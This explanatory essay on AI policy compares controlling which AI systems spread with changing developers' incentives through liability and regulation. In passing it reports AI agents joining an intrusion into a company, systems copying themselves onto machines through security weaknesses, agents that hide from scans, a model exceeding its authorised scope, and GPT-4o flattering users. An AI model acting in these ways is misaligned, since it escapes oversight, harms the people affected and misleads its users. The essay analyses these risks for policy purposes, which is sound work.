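# AI Policy: Controlling Which Systems Spread versus Changing Decision-Makers' Incentives

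## What it means to shape selection and what it means to change incentives

Policies for reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence can affect which AI systems and companies grow, or what the people who run those companies stand to gain or lose by their choices. Writers who see AI development as a kind of evolution, in which the systems that compete best come to dominate, tend to propose controls on what spreads, such as limits on the supply of chips or tests before release. Writers who see it as people responding to incentives tend to propose legal liability, agreements between competitors and rules for company managers. Whether these two views call for different policies is disputed.

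### Ten developers

Ten companies each sell an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking a series of actions) for office work, and each has 100 customers. Five companies are careful and test a new agent for six months before they release it. The other five are careless and release theirs after a few weeks, so their agents cost less. Customers cannot see how much an agent has been tested. Carelessness is profitable, and at the start half of all customers use an agent from a careless company.

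Suppose that a few years later the share is 70%. Customers may have moved to the cheaper agents, so that each careful company now has 60 customers and each careless company has 140, though no company has changed how it works. This is between-actor change, in which some actors grow while others shrink, leave or enter. Or customers may have stayed where they were while the managers of two careful companies saw their rivals' profits and dropped the tests, leaving seven careless companies out of ten. This is within-actor change, in which the same actors behave differently. Someone who knows only that the share rose from 50% to 70% cannot tell which happened.

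In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long everybody still moving is on that road, and an observer might think they planned well. If the petrol stations then move to another road, the pattern of travel changes even though no traveller has changed course. Similarly, Alchian argued, an economist can predict what kinds of firm will prevail under new conditions without predicting that any single firm will change. He also warned that finding survivors well suited to their surroundings does not prove that anyone adapted.

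A government can lower the 70% in either way. It can have an inspector examine each agent and keep the untested ones off the market. Even if the managers of the careless companies learn nothing, their products disappear and their customers go elsewhere. Alternatively, it can pass a law that makes companies pay for the harm their agents do. Suppose testing costs a company $10 million a year, and an untested agent does an average of $15 million of harm a year, against $2 million for a tested one. Under the law, skipping the tests costs the company $15 million a year, while running them costs $12 million, including the remaining harm. A manager who compares these costs brings the tests back, and all ten companies stay in business.

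A variant is one of several versions that differ in traits passed on when they are copied. Here the variants are the ten agents, or the ten ways of making them. The selection environment is the set of conditions that determine which variants grow, are copied or are removed, including the inspector and the customers' taste for low prices. Fitness is the rate at which a variant multiplies relative to its rivals. A fitter variant is not necessarily a better one, and the careless agents were fitter until the inspector arrived. An incentive is what a decision-maker expects to gain or lose by acting one way rather than another, such as the $10 million. The selection framing is the view that outcomes depend mainly on which variants multiply and which disappear. The incentive framing is the view that outcomes depend mainly on what decision-makers stand to gain or lose, and on how they respond.

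### The three conditions for selection

Competition alone does not produce selection. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it, and most later writers follow him. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble the ones they derive from (inheritance), and some variants must leave more successors than others (unequal multiplication). Together these form a cycle that can repeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* distinguishes a wider sense of "natural selection", which refers to the whole cycle, from a narrower sense, which refers to only one contributor to it.

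Inheritance is the easiest condition to overlook. If the ten companies drew lots every January to decide whether to test that year, the careless ones would still gain customers each year, but last year's winners would be no more likely than last year's losers to be careless this year, and the share of careless products would keep falling back towards half. Inheritance does not require genes or exact copying. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which starts its evolutionary argument for AI risk from Lewontin's conditions, requires only some resemblance between one version and the next. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes competitive pressure from selection pressure, because competitive pressure can exist where no adaptation is possible.

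What fills these roles in AI depends on the level at which one looks.

The lowest level is training, in which developers use gradient descent to adjust a model's internal numbers step by step and improve its score on a training objective. Hammond and colleagues call this the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, but they liken it to the development of a single organism. The comparison fits because one model changes and nothing multiplies. The three conditions hold more plainly across training runs. Developers try different data and settings, which supplies variation. They reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked, so even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors. They continue the promising runs and abandon the rest.

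Among released models, the variants are rival products and the modified versions that users make of them. Models inherit traits through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and through imitation. Hendrycks illustrates imitation with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft built its replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a competitor's product. Variants multiply by gaining customers and downloads. Buyers, developers and regulators influence this spread when they decide which models to use, copy or ban.

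The clearest experiment is at the level of agents copied in use. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, put twenty agents to work on arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All twenty ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round, the average at the start of that market, therefore lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable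 survivors.

Over ten runs of each market, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where errors were penalised and fell from 37% to 10% where longer text was penalised. The second market had no rule against accuracy, but agents that write less also reason less, so removing the wordy agents also removed the accurate ones. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy in that version rose from 38% to 67%. The change varied too much across ten runs to be statistically significant, but it was large enough that some of the rise to 94% may come from the rewording itself. The fall to 10% went against that drift, so it is stronger evidence of selection.

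The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned how the market paid them. In this experiment, a charge per token worked entirely through the removal of some agents and the copying of others, even though it resembles a standard incentive. The researchers built all three conditions into their market, so the experiment doesn't show how often they occur in real markets.

Real environments also change from one moment to the next. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which starts from an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 when about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents under evaluation joined an intrusion into the company Hugging Face, gives a model of this. In 80% of generations the copies that complete their task are the ones that multiply, and in the other 20% it is the copies that observe a rule of conduct. A lineage (all the descendants of one ancestor) whose copies always go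 for the task dies out the first time conduct matters. To see what does best, suppose that each successful copy leaves two copies and each unsuccessful one none, and let *f* be the share of copies that go for the task. The lineage then multiplies by 2*f* in a task generation and by 2(1 − *f*) in a conduct generation, so its long-run growth rate is

0.8 log(2*f*) + 0.2 log(2(1 − *f*)),

which is highest at *f* = 0.8. Such a lineage grows by about 21% a generation, while one with *f* = 0.99 shrinks by about as much. If a regulator made conduct count in half of all generations, the best share would fall to one half, without any copy having to weigh the new rule.

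Companies are the highest level. Their variants are ways of working, which persist from year to year and spread when staff change jobs or rivals imitate them. Alchian treated profit as the test of survival, and noted that a firm needs only positive profits, which go to firms that do better than their actual competitors, even if those competitors perform badly. Inheritance is weakest at this level because a manager can quickly abandon a practice. Selection and learning also mix most here. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates the selection of inherited behaviour from a "Lamarckian" channel, in which an individual passes on improvements acquired during its own life. A company that learns a lesson and then grows has gone through both, and so has an agent that rewrites its own instructions before somebody copies it.

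Who controls the copying also matters. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) accepts the distinction, though it criticises them for overstating how near the danger is. Breeding does not guarantee safety. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that farmers bred livestock for traits that left human control intact, whereas developers will probably select AI for cognitive ability, which may erode that control.

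### Six tools

The dispute is over six policy tools. People usually classify compute gatekeeping, deployment filters and fitness criteria as ways to shape selection, and liability, coordination agreements and the regulation of decision-makers as ways to change incentives.

| Tool | What it is | What it acts on | Who must act for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute gatekeeping | Control over who may obtain or use the large quantities of chips needed to train or run advanced AI | Which projects can produce new models or run many copies | Chip makers, cloud companies and export authorities, who must identify buyers and refuse some of them |
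| Deployment filter | A test or approval that a system must pass before release or wide copying | Which finished variants reach users | Testers who can tell safe systems from unsafe ones, and an authority able to stop a release |
| Fitness criterion | The measure by which some systems are kept, copied or bought rather than others, such as user ratings, benchmark scores or purchasing rules | How fast each admitted variant multiplies | Whoever does the choosing: developers, benchmark designers, large buyers |
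| Liability | A legal duty to pay for harm that one has caused | The expected cost of careless conduct | Injured people who sue, courts that can trace the harm, and companies able to pay |
| Coordination agreement | A commitment among competitors or states to accept the same restraint | The loss a developer suffers by being careful alone | All the main competitors, each able to see whether the others comply |
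| Regulation of decision-makers | Rules on what the people and organisations that build or deploy AI must do, with penalties | Conduct inside the company | Lawmakers, inspectors, and managers who take the penalties seriously |

Compute gatekeeping, deployment filters and fitness criteria can work even if the developer never changes its mind, as long as someone else controls the chips, the approval or the purchase. The other three work only if someone inside the company notices the changed incentives and acts on them.

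In practice the two kinds of tools depend on each other. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want assessors to check whether a deployed agent can create new instances of itself, pass on its prompts, memories or tools, vary them, undergo selection on those variations, and access outside resources such as cloud computers. Release would then depend on fixed limits that bar agents from obtaining cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves unsupervised, and that require every variant to be signed and revocable. To make this deployment filter enforceable, Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, which is a rule for decision-makers.

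### Three positions

The first position is that policy should control which systems and companies spread, because outcomes depend on it. On this view, persuading one developer to act responsibly achieves little if a less scrupulous rival takes its customers.

Others hold that policy should instead change what decision-makers gain or lose. AI systems spread because people train, release and buy them, and those people will choose differently when being careless leaves them worse off than being careful.

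A third view is that shaping selection and changing incentives are the same policies described in two ways. Among the ten developers, a careless company may start testing to get its product past the inspector, in which case a rule about what spreads would have changed the company's conduct. Another careless company may ignore the liability law and go bankrupt, in which case a rule about costs would have removed a variant from the market.

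## The case for controlling which AI systems spread

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known case for this position in 2023. He argued that competition between companies and between armies will push them to rely on whichever AI agents perform best, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. He also argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own traits at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He concluded that the most influential agents will probably be selfish.

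Small advantages are enough to make some AI systems spread more than others. Suppose one company instructs its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it has more options, so over time it earns more and other companies imitate it. Or suppose customers can switch one agent off in a minute, while another is so built into a firm's operations that removing it would halt work for a week. After a few years of budget cuts, most of the agents still running will be the kind that is hard to remove, even if nobody designed them to resist shutdown.

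Hendrycks expected careful developers to lose out to less scrupulous ones, and he argued that competitors may take a risk even when they understand it. In one of his examples, military leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they give their weapons more autonomy, and a 100% chance of losing the war if they don't but the enemy does. Rational leaders may then choose to give the weapons more autonomy.

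Animals sometimes help each other, so he also considered whether AIs might come to help people without any policy. Some animals help those who return the favour, but an AI far more capable than any human would gain little from human favours. Animals also help their relatives. In biology, a gene for helping relatives spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is what the helper loses. Between humans and AIs *r* is close to zero, so almost no benefit to people would be large enough for helping them to spread. Two agents built on the same model have an *r* close to one, so this mechanism would lead AIs to favour each other.

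His historical evidence comes from AI research. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. The deep-learning systems that replaced such programs can do far more, but their makers cannot fully explain how they work. Researchers gave up transparency to gain performance, which fits his argument. But nobody chose or rejected those systems based on how well they resisted control, so this history supports the claim about competition better than the claim about selfishness.

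In the body of his paper, Hendrycks discusses three remedies: better training objectives, internal safeguards (such as an "artificial conscience" that blocks harmful actions) and institutions, from government regulation to coalitions of AIs that restrain any AI seeking too much power. In the conclusion he gives a different list, recommending research on AI safety, which would help people remove unsafe agents from the population; no legal rights for AIs for several decades; and enough cooperation among companies and states to end competitive pressure. The advice on rights follows from the concern about copying, because if an AI had a right not to be switched off, people could no longer decide which AIs persist. The cooperation he calls for is a coordination agreement, one of the tools for changing incentives.

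His model for regulation is aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves the design of an aircraft before it enters service, and deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over twenty years. But many aviation rules followed crashes, and he wants AI rules to come before the first disaster.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen thought this argument was not rigorous enough to support its conclusion. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not built a formal model, since such models are common in evolutionary biology and economics. Cowen wanted the model to reflect that, at least at first, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and many do not want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to include people's ability to write contracts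 that tie AIs' rewards to results, as employers do with staff, and to stop investing in AIs that shirk.

The first of these facts fits into a very small model. Suppose a ruthless agent wins 10% more work each quarter than a scrupulous one, and buyers discover and drop a fraction *d* of ruthless agents each quarter. Relative to scrupulous agents, ruthless ones then multiply by

1.1 × (1 − *d*)

each quarter. They spread if this number is above 1, which means if *d* is below about 9%. If buyers catch 2% a quarter, ruthless agents grow from 1% of the market to half of it in about 61 quarters, or 15 years. If buyers catch 15%, ruthless agents die out. If each round lasted a week instead of a quarter, the same rise at 2% would take about 14 months.

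The outcome therefore depends on how often buyers notice, how much ruthlessness helps and how quickly generations follow one another, so evolution alone doesn't show whether Hendrycks or Cowen is right. Hendrycks had reason to expect a low *d*, because an agent that only appears useful will spread as readily as one that is useful. Controls on spread can be seen as attempts to raise *d* above the break-even point or to reduce the 10% advantage.

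Contracts work only on AIs that respond to rewards. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, the population of agents changed even though the agents never learned how the market paid them.

### Keeping copying in human hands

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In the abstract, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. They argue that the greatest danger lies in ecosystem scenarios, where the spread of self-copying systems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even when the systems are very simple.

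Such a system could do harm without being as clever as a person. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, gives the example of the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper on the ethics of robots that evolve, similarly argued that robots with the intelligence of an animal could do significant harm, especially if many of them cooperated.

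Evolution also has good uses. KVAB's *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a press release from the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs, describes evolution inside a closed "sandbox" as an interesting way to find solutions that people would not easily find. The concern is evolution outside the sandbox, where nobody sets limits or removes bad variants.

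Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose three measures. The first is to gate replication, controlling when an AI system may make or launch copies so that it cannot do so on its own. The second is to treat model variants as genetic material by tracking whatever passes traits from one system to the next, such as fine-tuned versions, merged models and adapters (small add-on files that change how a model behaves). The third is to reshape selection pressures by changing what gets a system copied, so that deceiving people or escaping their control no longer helps it spread.

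The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that human control of AI reproduction must be centralised, absolute and complete, because any imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to escape it. Suppose a million agents are running on computers without permission, and ten of them can hide from a scan. The scan removes 99.9% of the others and leaves about 1,000, so the share of hiders rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. After a second scan, one ordinary agent and all ten hiders remain, so about 90% of the agents are hiders. The scans have removed almost a million unwanted agents without creating any hiders, so they do harm only if the hiders then multiply into the space the others left. Because of that risk, preventing unauthorised copying is safer than removing the copies afterwards.

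A regulator who wants to control replication first has to know which systems can replicate and pass on changes. Rana and Singh argue that regulators cannot learn this from most current frameworks, which assess a model's intended use, capabilities and human oversight. Such checks can miss the point at which a system occasionally updated by its developer becomes a population of agents that persist, change and compete. Rana and Singh propose lineage records covering system prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, the models that score answers during training, and deployment settings. If an inspector found a dangerous flaw in one adapter, the records would show which agents had inherited it, and the developer could revoke those agents. Rana and Singh also want closed environments for running agents, independent logs of the agents' riskiest actions, and shutdown tests under unfamiliar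 conditions.

They call for measurable thresholds, but most of the limits they list are prohibitions or requirements without a number. They do not specify how much inheritance or variation would make a system dangerous. Lineage records also depend on developers keeping them, and anyone who downloads a model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) can modify it privately without leaving a record.

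### Domesticated or feral

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute how far AI development resembles evolution in the wild. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they argue that Lewontin's three conditions are only a minimum, and that a process can meet them while being more or less Darwinian. In the clearest biological cases, small random changes pass from parents to offspring, but AI developers choose changes deliberately, sometimes redesign a system from scratch and borrow ideas from rivals. They compare this to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility and obedience, and even fierce competition among breeders need not produce aggressive animals.

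AI evolution that is less Darwinian is not always safer, because borrowing across lineages can speed up adaptation. *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) notes that bacteria often acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from unrelated bacteria. An AI might similarly find and add useful code instead of relying on a lucky mutation.

In Quillette, Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish creatures. He thinks the evolutionary worry is better grounded than the more common argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself because survival helps with almost any goal. But he argues that developers have kept today's systems fully domesticated.

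Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding under human control can go wrong. Evaluators will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and such tests are unlikely to reveal rare catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it, but an agent that handles ten million tasks a day would fail this way about ten times daily.

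Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders chose animals by their visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This shows that breeders can succeed without looking inside the organism. The precedent is less reassuring about rare failures, because a breeder who misjudges a dog gets one bad litter, while a developer who misjudges a model may already have sold it to millions of users.

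They also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, they want policy to address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that the principle doesn't account for the harm of doing without a technology. For example, he says resistance to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. But he accepts that a risk that is both catastrophic and irreversible may deserve special treatment.

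The two sides largely agree about copying. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, and Boudry and Friederich had already accepted that AIs reproducing without human supervision could seriously endanger human societies. The remaining disagreement is about timing. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction and exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorised copies on other machines. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

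Boudry thinks natural selection would need millions of generations in the wild to create autonomous drives and an instinct for self-preservation. That may be right if selection has to build such drives from nothing, but agents based on language models already have many human skills and habits, and selection can favour some of these over others. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, 25 rounds were enough to change the population's accuracy. The experiment used an artificial market, but its result suggests that Boudry's estimate is a poor guide to how long a harmful change would take.

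### Compute gatekeeping

Advanced AI chips come from a small number of companies, so a government can control them more easily than it can control software. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022. It rates a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip performs each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, for years a standard chip for training large models, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and scores about 15,800. In October 2023, the United States set the main limit at 4,800.

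The policy has changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped presuming it would deny licences to sell certain chips scoring below 21,000 to China, and began judging applications case by case. This gave Nvidia a chance to sell China its H200, which has about the same score as the H100 but more memory. Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its August 2026 sales forecast, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*.

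Compute thresholds determine which models come with extra duties, but don't restrict who can buy chips. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. If a developer's H100 chips run at 40% of their peak speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, reaching 10²⁵ operations takes about 2,900 chips running for 100 days, and reaching 10²⁶ in the same time takes ten times as many. Projects of this size need large data centres and a great deal of money, so a regulator has few companies to watch.

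Projects below the threshold can still produce strong models. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was among the strongest freely downloadable models of its time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that its training took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit within the limits of the first export rules, and sold it to Chinese customers until the United States tightened the rules in 2023.

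Smugglers also get around the export rules. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Controls on physical shipments do little to stop customers from renting chips in another country's data centres.

A more serious gap for the argument about selection appears after a model is trained. Chips limit how many copies of a model can run at once, but not which copies run. A user can change an agent's system prompt without any training. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the original training. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used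 to train the original. Most of the adapters and fine-tuned versions that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to treat as genetic material use far less than that. Controlling access to compute can therefore slow the arrival of new and more capable models, but it has little effect on competition among the many variants of an existing model.

### Deployment filters

The European Union has the strongest legal power of this kind over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and require access to the model to run its own evaluation. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern,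 it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This differs from the aviation system that Hendrycks proposed. An aircraft maker needs approval before its aircraft enters service, while an AI developer may release a general-purpose model in the EU without asking permission, and the Commission can act afterwards. The EU filter therefore limits a model's spread more than its entry to the market. It works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can switch off access. If the developer has published the weights, a recall cannot remove copies that users have already downloaded. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August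 2027 to comply.

A separate European law of July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, the Act's rules for AI models apply, but its rules for many of their most sensitive uses do not.

Developers also filter their own systems. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope that OpenAI had authorised, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Going by that report, a filter stopped a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) before any customer could use it. OpenAI could act quickly, and it knew far more about the model than an outside authority would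 have.

But nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the decision, and OpenAI could reverse it. The decision kept the model from the public but did not necessarily end its use inside the company. It also left in place the training methods and data that produced the model, and if OpenAI reuses these, later models may inherit the same tendency. Rivals were free to continue. Two days after the news about Astra, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model, as 9to5Google reported, though Google restricted access at first. A supporter of the selection framing would want a filter that binds every developer and is run by someone other than the developer. It is unclear how often such a filter would misjudge a system. Audit laws and the White House accord of September 2026 also involve outsiders, but they mostly target developers' conduct.

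### Fitness criteria

Even without a ban, how fast a system spreads depends on what people reward. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they expressed harmful ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first account, on 29 April, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

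OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. During training, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model towards those that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In this early assessment, the company thought that several changes had probably combined to cause the problem. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its other evaluations looked good and the small group of users who had tried the model seemed to like it.

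User approval shaped GPT-4o during training, and OpenAI then used it to help decide which version to release. Cowen had predicted that AIs would evolve to please people, and Hendrycks had warned in 2023 that rewarding models for what people believe to be right could produce "yes men". Both happened with GPT-4o, and the two predictions are compatible because an answer can please a user and still harm them.

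The case also bears on Boudry's claim that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone because, once it is in use, its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives people successfully. GPT-4o had no such stake in any ordinary sense. But if developers train the next version on users' ratings, pleasant but misleading answers can make that version more misleading, even if the model intends nothing. The outcome also supports Boudry's comparison with domestication, because people noticed the trait, disliked it and removed it within days. They could do so because everyone was using a version that OpenAI controlled.

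Public leaderboards involve a similar kind of choice. LMArena ranks models by having users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models. Testing many variants and publishing only the best result inflates the score. If all 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would still, on average, exceed their true quality by about two standard deviations of the measurement error. Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version that the public could download was added later and ranked 32nd.

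This kind of leaderboard rewards models that people like to talk to and developers with the resources to submit many variants. A different scoring rule would favour different models without a ban. For example, if the site published every variant's score, submitting many would be less of an advantage.

Governments influence the fitness of AI systems as large buyers. An agency could refuse to buy any agent that lacks the lineage records proposed by Rana and Singh, and developers that already kept such records would gain customers. But purchasing rules need not favour safety. President Trump signed an order in July 2025 telling US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". In February 2026 he told agencies to stop using models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, after the company refused to let the military use them for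 mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. Whatever the merits of the dispute, dropping a supplier for keeping such limits gives an advantage to suppliers without them.

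## The case for changing what developers stand to gain or lose

People made every decision in the GPT-4o episode, from training on users' ratings to withdrawing the update. Supporters of the incentive framing think that most AI development works this way, and that investors, managers and customers would choose differently if the consequences changed.

A dispute between Disney and Character.ai is a small example of a legal threat changing a developer's behavior. Character.ai's app lets users create chatbots, many of which imitate celebrities or fictional characters. In 2025 Disney sent the company a letter demanding that it stop using characters such as Elsa and Darth Vader, and Character.ai removed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). The company presumably expected a lawsuit to cost more than the characters were worth.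 No authority tested the chatbots or limited the company's supply of chips.

Changing developers' incentives also keeps responsibility with someone who can answer for the harm. A company can pay compensation, hand over documents and dismiss a manager. An AI agent has no assets, so its victims would gain nothing by suing it. If governments treated harmful AI as the product of an evolutionary process, companies could blame that process for their own choices.

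An inspector who decides which agents may enter the market has to know which ones are dangerous. Making companies pay for the harm their agents do also gives them a reason to find this out themselves and to look for the cheapest way to prevent the harm. They still have that reason after release, when a new system prompt or adapter could make an approved agent dangerous.

### Making developers pay for harm

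Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets out the standard theory of liability in *Liability for accidents* (2008). Let *x* be the amount a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The total expected cost to society is

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

Under strict liability, a company pays *h* whenever it causes an accident, even if it was careful. Its expected cost then equals society's, so the level of care that is cheapest for the company is also cheapest for society.

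Suppose an agent could cause an accident that does $100 million of harm. Without testing, the probability is 10% a year. Spending $2 million on tests lowers it to 4%, and spending $6 million lowers it to 1%. The total expected cost is $10 million with no tests, $6 million with the cheaper tests and $7 million with the more expensive ones. A company that has to pay for accidents chooses the cheaper tests, and no official has to work out which level is best.

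Most accident law uses a different rule, negligence, under which a company pays only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts require $2 million of tests, the company buys them and owes nothing when an accident happens anyway. It takes the right amount of care, but it may sell too many risky products. Suppose an agent brings in $5 million a year and costs the company $2 million, but costs society $6 million in total. The company will launch it even though society loses $1 million a year. Under strict liability the company would face the full $6 million and drop the product.

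Shavell notes that negligence fails in the same way for anything courts struggle to include in the standard of care, such as research. This matters for AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that negligence would push developers only to follow established safety practices, while strict liability would also reward them for finding better ones.

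American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting with explosives. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell accepts the first condition and rejects the second. If courts applied the second condition to AI agents, developers of even very dangerous agents could escape strict liability once those agents became common.

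### When damages fall short of the harm

Liability gives a company the right incentive only if its expected damages equal the expected harm. Suppose that a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion of harm, and that its developer is worth $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million. A court cannot collect more than the company has, so the expected liability is 1/1,000 of $10 billion, or $10 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $30 million would save society an expected $70 million on net, but a company that looked only at its own finances would not buy it.

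Higher damages would not help with a company that can lose at most $10 billion. The company would also gain nothing from a safeguard that cut the harm from $100 billion to $50 billion, since either amount would bankrupt it. As Weil put it in Noema, a company past the point of bankruptcy has no reason to care about additional harm. Lawyers and economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is smaller for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but that developer could still cause more harm than it could pay for.

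Expected damages also fall short when victims cannot prove what caused their loss. Shavell proposes raising the damages in proportion. If a company pays in only one case out of four, damages of four times the harm restore the incentive. But higher damages make the first problem worse, because a company that could afford the harm itself may be unable to afford four times as much.

Sometimes nobody sues. If an agent costs ten million people $50 each, the harm totals $500 million, but no one will pay a lawyer to recover $50 unless the victims can sue together. The developer may also have closed before the harm appears. In the worst case, the harm could stop the courts from working, so the law would give the company no reason to prevent it.

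Shavell had compared liability with safety regulation much earlier, in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1983 working paper that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. He identified four determinants of which works better:

- **Knowledge of the risk.** Liability does well when companies understand their activities better than officials do.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation does well when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for.
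- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Regulation does well when victims are unlikely to sue.
- **Administrative costs.** Liability has an advantage because it costs money mainly when harm occurs, while regulators must also supervise companies that never harm anyone. Lawsuits are expensive, though. By the estimates that Shavell cites, the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

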